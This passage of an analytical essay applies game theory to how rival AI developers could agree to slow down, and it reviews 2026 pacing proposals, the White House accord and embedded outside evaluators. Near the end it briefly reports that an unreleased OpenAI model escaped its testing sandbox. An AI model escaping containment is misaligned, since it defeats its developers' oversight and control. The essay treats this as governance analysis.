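Taking turns is easier to sustain than a single coin toss, because a developer that has a bad year can expect a good one next. Suppose the accords alternate each year and any departure ends the arrangement permanently. B gives up 1.1 by staying through a year of the first accord, but gains 2 the following year. It stays if a payoff next year is worth at least 55 percent as much to it as the same payoff now.

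Taking turns does not require much patience, but the developer that goes second must also believe that its turn will come. If one developer could win the race within a year, the second has little reason to wait. Taking turns also doesn't work for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download.

### Linking one issue to another

*Issue linkage* means negotiating two issues together, so that a party's gain on one makes up for its loss on the other. Folmer, Mouche and Ragland (1993), in *Interconnected games and international environmental problems*, proposed it as an alternative to financial side payments between countries.

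Suppose C is short of computing power and A has some to spare. Lending it would lower A's payoff by 1.5 and raise C's by 3.5.

| Agreement | Change for A | Change for C |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | +4 | −3 |
| Loan of computing power | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| Both together | +2.5 | +0.5 |

C would refuse the slowdown by itself and A would refuse the loan by itself, but both gain from the package. The package works whenever C gains more than 3 from the loan and A loses less than 4 by making it, so it can work even if the loan hurts A more than it helps C.

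Folmer and colleagues consider only parties that weigh payoffs on one issue against payoffs on the other. A developer that puts safety strictly first does not do this, so a gain on a commercial issue will not persuade it to accept a loss of safety.

Linkage can also discourage developers from staying outside an agreement while benefiting from the restraint of others. This works only if the second issue is a *club good*, which members can share and keep from outsiders. In the example with six identical developers, each gets 1.4 if all six show restraint, and one that leaves gets 2.0. All six will stay if members also share a benefit worth more than 0.6 to each, and a developer that leaves loses it. If outsiders can still get half the benefit, it has to be worth more than 1.2.

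*R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1995) shows that cooperation on research, used as the club good, can stabilise a climate treaty that countries would otherwise leave. But *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) explains that the advantage shared research gives members over outsiders shrinks as more countries join, so members may turn away countries that want to take part.

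### When the threat of exclusion is empty

After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, *Back to Kyoto?* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002) used a model of the world economy to test whether the European Union, Japan and Russia could bring it back by sharing research with it only if it met its Kyoto target. In the model, if members gained enough from sharing research, all four would be better off under an agreement covering both emissions and research, and none would want to leave.

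The threat to exclude the United States from joint research was not credible. The other three had more to gain from the research than the United States did, and in the model they valued it more than the climate benefits of American participation. Over the period to 2050, there was no case in which all three preferred to carry out the threat, so the United States could expect to share the research without cutting its emissions.

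A would face a similar problem if it offered C safety research in return for a slowdown. If C refused, A would have to withhold research that could make C's models less dangerous. The more A fears a catastrophe, the harder that threat is to believe. A could more easily withhold computing power, but if C accepted the offer, it might use the extra computing power to speed up.

Buchner and colleagues found a comparable side effect. When the four shared research without limiting emissions, global emissions in 2050 were almost 50 percent higher than if the European Union, Japan and Russia had kept their Kyoto targets. The research made economies grow faster, which raised emissions more than cleaner technology reduced them. If A lends C computing power, A has to check that C does not use it to train more capable models.

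Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, proposes a consortium of AI developers that share their model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Members would announce large training runs in advance and contribute computing power. A member that broke the rules would lose access to the shared weights within 72 hours, but it could keep any weights it had already copied. Sharing weights would also help every member develop AI faster. Young's argument that cooperation would last is only a sketch. It relies on a theorem about perfect monitoring, but audits in the paper's model miss a fifth of the violations they look for.

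Governments can instead supply the benefit that is linked to safety. OpenAI gives the example of electronics manufacturers that had to switch to lead-free solder to sell their products in the European Union. A competitor that kept using lead could not sell there, so manufacturers that complied had little to fear from it in that market. Access to a large market could similarly reward careful AI developers, without competitors having to give each other anything.

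### Restraint in return for restraint

Both developers slow down in the original deal, but that is not enough for C, so A could offer to slow down more than C does. Suppose A releases its next model several months after C's, and as a result A loses 3.5 in sales and C gains 3.2. The payoffs are then 2.5 for A and 10.2 for C, and both do better than in a race.

Under a common standard, developers restrain themselves equally. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards to keep people in control of increasingly capable AI. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability. The standards are meant to let companies take precautions without falling behind less careful rivals.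 OpenAI had earlier paused training of its most capable models to work on safety, weakening its competitive position without knowing whether other laboratories were equally careful.

Developers can trade restraint only if they can compare how much each is offering. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that its chief scientist concedes the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The scores also don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

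A developer can also go first and hope that others follow. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hopes other laboratories will build on the practice. Going first requires no agreement, but it gives C no reason to change its mind if C prefers a race.

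### Agreements that wait for enough members

A *participation threshold* keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough parties have joined. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries to join, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

If the agreement among six identical developers takes effect only when all six sign, a developer that refuses gets 0 instead of 2.0, because the others race too. Each developer therefore prefers to sign and get 1.4.

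A threshold can also replace payments when one developer cares much more than the rest. Suppose A again gains 1.2 from each developer's restraint and shows restraint whatever the others do. The other five agree to show restraint only if all five sign. Any of them that refused would get just 0.4, from A's restraint, so all five sign. A then gets 6.2 without paying anyone, compared with 5.0 when it had to pay the two developers that stayed out.

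Countries may choose a treaty's minimum participation threshold themselves. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models this choice together with the decision to join. In the model, countries settle on a threshold, and a treaty among some of them takes effect.

In experiments reported in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), minimum participation thresholds worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to join. When it required only some players to join, players often blocked agreements that would have benefited the members, possibly because they thought it unfair to let others benefit for free. Six AI developers may likewise reject a useful pact among four of them because the other two would benefit without joining.

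A threshold works only if developers believe the others will stick to it. If one of the six identical developers refuses to sign, the other five would rather go ahead with the agreement anyway, just as they would rather ignore a clause ending it when a member leaves. A developer that expects this will refuse to sign.

A threshold also gives bargaining power to any party whose signature is essential. After the United States left the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which obtained concessions that weakened it. Thresholds do not stop parties from leaving later. Grabisch and colleagues point out that Canada left the protocol after signing it. A threshold also cannot help with a developer like C, which would rather race even if everyone else agreed to slow down.

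### Stepping aside for a rival

In an unusual concession, OpenAI pledged in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

To see when a firm might benefit from stepping aside, suppose again that the winner of a race gains 10 if AGI is safe, and that every firm loses 12 in a catastrophe, which has a 50 percent chance of happening. A trailing firm with a 25 percent chance of winning expects ¼ × ½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = −4.75 if it keeps racing. If it steps aside, it gives up the prize but still loses 12 in a catastrophe, so it does better if stepping aside cuts the chance of catastrophe from 50 percent to below about 40 percent.

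The promise has weaknesses. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to qualify. Several rivals could also qualify at once, and a developer might go faster to be the one that receives help.

It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new principles that omit it, and Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the commitment. Altman instead expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. But the old charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026.

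### Sharing the benefits of winning

A leader could make stepping aside more attractive to the trailing firm by promising it a share of the prize. With a share of one tenth, the trailing firm steps aside if the probability of catastrophe falls below about 44 percent. With a share of one quarter, equal to its chance of winning, it loses nothing by stepping aside even if the danger stays the same.

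The money could also go to the public. Under a *windfall clause*, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. When the winner must give away half the prize, the trailing firm steps aside if the probability of catastrophe falls below about 45 percent, even though it receives nothing. The clause works because a smaller prize gives every firm less reason to race, and its effect is about the same as promising the trailing firm a tenth of the prize.

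A windfall clause has this effect only if it applies to whichever firm wins. If A signs and C does not, C still races for the full prize. The clause must also be enforceable against a company that may by then be extremely rich and powerful.

OpenAI's existing promises are much vaguer. Its charter commits it to using its influence over AGI for the benefit of all. In *Our principles*, Altman calls for universal prosperity and suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models. Neither document commits OpenAI to sharing a specific portion of its profits with the public or competitors, so neither gives a rival much financial reason to slow down.

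### Payments in disguise

Some of these concessions are payments in another form. If a law prohibits A from paying C 3.5 in cash, it probably also prohibits A from giving C computing power worth 3.5. It probably prohibits a share of future profits too, since BRG's unlawful payments to HBJ included a share of BRG's revenue.

| Concession | Is it a payment in disguise? | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
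| Lottery or taking turns | No | The accords may restrict output |
| Free or cheap computing power | Yes | Similar to a cash payment |
| Shared safety research | Usually not | Small if the companies keep competing |
| Slowing down more than a rival | Partly, because customers move to the rival | Restricting output or dividing the market |
| Participation threshold | No | Depends on what the agreement restricts |
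| Stepping aside and assisting | Not unless the leader shares its profits | Ending competition between the two |
| Share of profits for a rival | Yes | Similar to a cash payment |
| Share of profits for the public | No | Probably small |

A concession can be legally risky without being a payment. HBJ and BRG, for example, also traded promises to stay out of each other's territory. Concessions carry the least legal risk when they leave the developers competing for customers, as joint safety research does.

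Changing the form of a payment does not overcome a refusal based on safety. If a developer will not drop a safety test for cash because of the added danger, it should not drop the test for computing power of the same value.

### What could move a developer that puts safety first

Suppose A wants only to minimise the probability of a catastrophe, and believes that its safety test lowers that probability by 2 percentage points. C wants both developers to drop the test, which would earn C 6 more. C offers in return to let outside evaluators examine its models during training, which would cost C 1. If A believes that these evaluations would lower the probability by 3 points, it should accept, because it would expect the total risk to fall by 1 point, and C would still gain 5.

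C does not have to share A's estimates. It may think the test and the evaluators are equally useless and prefer the cheaper one. Disagreement about risk can prevent a deal based on payments, but here it makes a deal easier, because each developer gives up something it values less than the other does.

Money might work in the same way if A could spend it on safety. If C's payment let A hire researchers who would lower the risk by 3 points, A should accept it in exchange for dropping the test. The earlier conclusion that such a developer's largest compensable risk is zero assumes that money cannot buy safety. If it can, a consistent developer refuses only when the safety it could buy would not make up for the added danger. C might still prefer to fund independent researchers, since a payment to A could be illegal.

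A developer that follows an absolute rule, or takes offence at the offer, may refuse even an exchange that lowers the total risk. It might respond better to a concession on something that C also holds sacred, as some participants did in the experiments on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

Because A puts safety first, it would give up any amount of revenue to lower the risk, but it would not lend C computing power that C might use to speed up. C can take advantage of A's priority in negotiations. If a race carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, A prefers even a weak agreement from C that lowers the risk to 19 percent over no agreement. A can hold out for more only if it thinks C will improve the offer.

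A should keep its test until the evaluators have access to C's models, and should be free to bring it back if they lose that access. If A drops the test earlier, C could delay or withdraw its own concession, leaving A with the added risk.

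## Agreements AI developers have made

AI developers made their first joint promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House that they would test models for dangerous capabilities before release and share information about risks. In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level, but each company set that level for itself. None of these promises was legally binding, involved payments between the companies or set a common limit on how fast they could develop AI.

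### The call to slow down

The July 2026 staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that they would be ready if one became necessary (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories did not promise to slow down, and most had no power to commit their employers. But Fortune (2026) lists some who had influence, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

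Support was uneven across laboratories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, saved on the day of publication, with 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. According to Axios, the signatories accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped to word the statement. By September, he was talking to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought a consensus would be hard to reach.

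Amodei proposed three steps that month. First, each company would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two need partners. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Musk replied only "Dario is right", while Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI.

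In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better ones), and pacing in general. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During this period, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

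### The White House accord

Rival AI developers signed only one document together in 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, the president of OpenAI, and the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips the others train their models on.

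Each company agreed to four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
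3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing. They also did not agree on any limit to the pace of development. The accord has no legal force. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

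Several companies attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir among the guests who did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 commitments.

Developers kept releasing new models after the accord. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released its most powerful models to date on 9 November, one of them only to vetted organisations. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's campaign, quotes an Anthropic product manager's explanation: "We called for pacing, not pausing." The common standards were still proposals two months later, when OpenAI published its own starting point for them.

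### What the evaluators may see

There has been more progress on embedding evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave company hardware and office space to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, along with roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

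| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may object publicly to a redaction but may not reveal what was redacted. These terms came out of a dispute in which Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because evidence about a model's risks can also be a trade secret.

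thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised. An episode in November supports the complaint. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A rival that wanted to know how fast Anthropic was moving would therefore have to take METR's word for much of it. That may be good enough for a rival that trusts METR, and it is far better than taking Anthropic's.

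### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have also written their competitors' behaviour into their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

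In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It reasons that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone applies them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a clause much like OpenAI's. Version 3, which the company adopted in February 2026, goes further by separating what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes the promise to delay a dangerous model depend on whether Anthropic has a significant lead. A company with a long lead loses the least by delaying, because it can wait without being overtaken.

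These clauses suit a developer that weighs safety against revenue. Once a rival has released a model that helps attackers, a second such model adds less danger, so a safeguard on it adds less safety for the same cost. A developer that gave safety strict priority would keep any safeguard that lowered the risk at all. It could relax one only if it believed that falling behind would make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by letting a less careful company lead the field. Anthropic makes roughly that argument, and it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether it is acting for that reason or for commercial ones.

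If one company is careless, a clause of this kind can also lead others to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's version limits this by requiring the company to stay stricter than the rival that prompted the adjustment. But if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this requirement with weak ones.

### Whether the least willing company sets the terms

When developers cannot pay each other, each will sign a common rule only if it prefers that rule to no agreement. Suppose six developers would accept a waiting period of at most 90, 60, 30, 14, 7 and 0 days. If all six must sign, there is no waiting period. The first five could agree on at most 7 days, and the first three on at most 30. These are upper estimates for the smaller groups, since each developer would probably accept a shorter wait if the others stayed outside. If payments were possible, the developer willing to wait 90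 days could pay the reluctant ones to accept a longer wait.

The accord fits this pattern quite well. Two weeks before the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators the same access as an employee, but the accord calls only for an outside auditor. Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed a slower pace, but the accord does not mention one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told the laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel or seeking anyone's permission, and he afterwards praised the accord as a significant step. Nvidia presumably had even less reason to want a slowdown, since its customers would then need fewer chips.

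However, the terms could have been weaker. An independent board committee and an outside auditor impose some burden, and a company that wanted no obligations could have declined to sign, as others in the room did. It is unclear how much the companies gave up. thezvi thinks it would be insane for a major laboratory to skip either its own tests or outside ones at this point, and if all six were already doing both, the agreement mostly describes their existing practice. The prediction is also easy to confirm by accident, because one can always call whoever liked the final text best the least willing party. The agreement is evidence for the prediction only if that party's reluctance was visible beforehand, as Zuckerberg's was.

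A good rival explanation is that the president set the terms. Trump had dismissed the campaign for pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the White House's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. On this account, the six companies might have agreed to more if someone else had set the terms.

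The companies also accepted no limit on speed in their earlier commitments, which they made under other governments, but hardly any developer wanted one then. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so the lack of a limit that year does not show that a reluctant signatory prevented one. An agreement between the two companies that have argued most openly for pacing would be a better test. Amodei has asked Congress for a speed limit and Altman has asked for shared standards, which suggests that even these two find a private limit hard to reach, although antitrust law alone could explain the difficulty.

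AI developers may also want different things. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published nine days after Amodei's first essay, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. A waiting period on recursive self-improvement would slow that work.

### Costly steps taken alone

The theory also predicts that developers will make costly restraint conditional on their rivals' restraint. The record is mixed.

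| Step | Company | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-like access for evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None |
| Pause in training the most advanced models | OpenAI | None |
| Delay of at least six weeks in training the next model | Anthropic | None |
| No general release of new frontier models until misuse detection improves | Anthropic | None |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic | None |
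| 60- to 90-day wait | Anthropic (proposed) | A law that binds every frontier developer |
| Voluntary pause | OpenAI (discussed) | Coordination with rivals |
| Common limits on the rate of progress | Anthropic (proposed) | Agreement among companies, with government support |

The waiting period supports the prediction most clearly, because Anthropic will wait 14 days by itself but wants a wait of 60 to 90 days if its rivals must wait too. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and a "first small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. If Anthropic extended it to 60 days without a law or a matching promise from its rivals, the prediction would have failed in this case.

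Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. If humans lose control after six more generations of models, the waits would add up to 84 days, or 360 to 540 days under the legal version. The actual delay would be shorter if work continues during the waits, and it can, because Anthropic may still use its older models to help with research. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. The race models give less support to unconditional restraint, because it slows a rival that races out of fear but can lead a rival to race if only fear of retaliation had held it back.

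The delay in training is the strongest evidence against the prediction. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" and points out that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it, while the 14-day wait is about a sixth. Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 further staff to safety work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI waited for the other. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which developers test a model.

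These steps do not refute the theory if the companies themselves gained from them. A company that cannot contain its own model has good reason to stop and find out why, even if its rivals learn nothing from the pause. In Gan's model, too, a laboratory acting alone will accept a month's delay if it removes enough danger. The theory should therefore predict only that developers attach conditions to a step when they lose more from it than they gain. This narrower prediction is more plausible but much harder to test, because outsiders can see a delay but not the company's reasons for it.

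According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus by the time of the September essay. Its shares began trading on 19 November. In late October, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month in training a new model, which it attributed to protecting the model's weights from theft. Eleven days after the share offering, Amodei described a six-week delay as a step towards pacing, for both security and alignment. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker concluded that Anthropic had missed its schedule and "rebrands the delay as heroic moral restraint".

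The delay was probably genuine, since investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, but the reason for it is less certain. Protecting the weights mainly guards Anthropic's own property, although a thief could also misuse them, and a company would do that even if it had no interest in pacing. But the share offering does not explain the timing of the announcements very well. Warning that a product may be catastrophic is unlikely to help sell shares, unless investors hear it as a boast, and Amodei made the most specific promises after the shares were sold.

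OpenAI's restraint also has a commercial explanation. In September, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, and a company in that position gives up less by training fewer models.

Amodei openly describes good publicity as a motive. When recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in adopting it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". If it works as described, skilled staff and customers reward restraint that competitors cannot legally pay for. It should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that require little sacrifice, such as admitting evaluators. Recruits probably would not reward a company for falling a year behind.

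### Inspectors before limits

A developer that slows down in exchange for others slowing down needs to know that they are doing so. One would therefore expect verification to come before limits, and in 2026 it largely did. The staff statement called for tools in July, Anthropic promised evaluators in September and brought in METR in October, and the first specific waiting period followed at the end of November. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's September proposals also included common measurements and rules for reporting incidents.

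In the Seoul commitments, 16 companies promised to stop at limits that nobody was to inspect. They could do this without inspection because each company chose its own limit and could interpret it later. OpenAI's pause in August also came before it had promised anyone employee-like access, but the pause was not part of an exchange, so no rival needed to verify it.

A simpler reason for the order is that companies give up less by admitting outside evaluators than by agreeing to limits. CNA reports that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. If so, evaluators may be a substitute for a limit rather than a first step towards one. Admitting them is also legally safer than agreeing on a limit.

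What the evaluators measure should help show whether companies want them only for reassurance or are laying the groundwork for a common limit. A company that wanted only reassurance would have them report on incidents and safeguards. METR's November estimate was about how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which a rival would need to know before agreeing to a common limit. This is some evidence that at least one company is laying that groundwork. To support a limit on several companies, evaluators would have to measure each one's pace in the same way, and the accord's signatories have not agreed on a common method even for testing safeguards.
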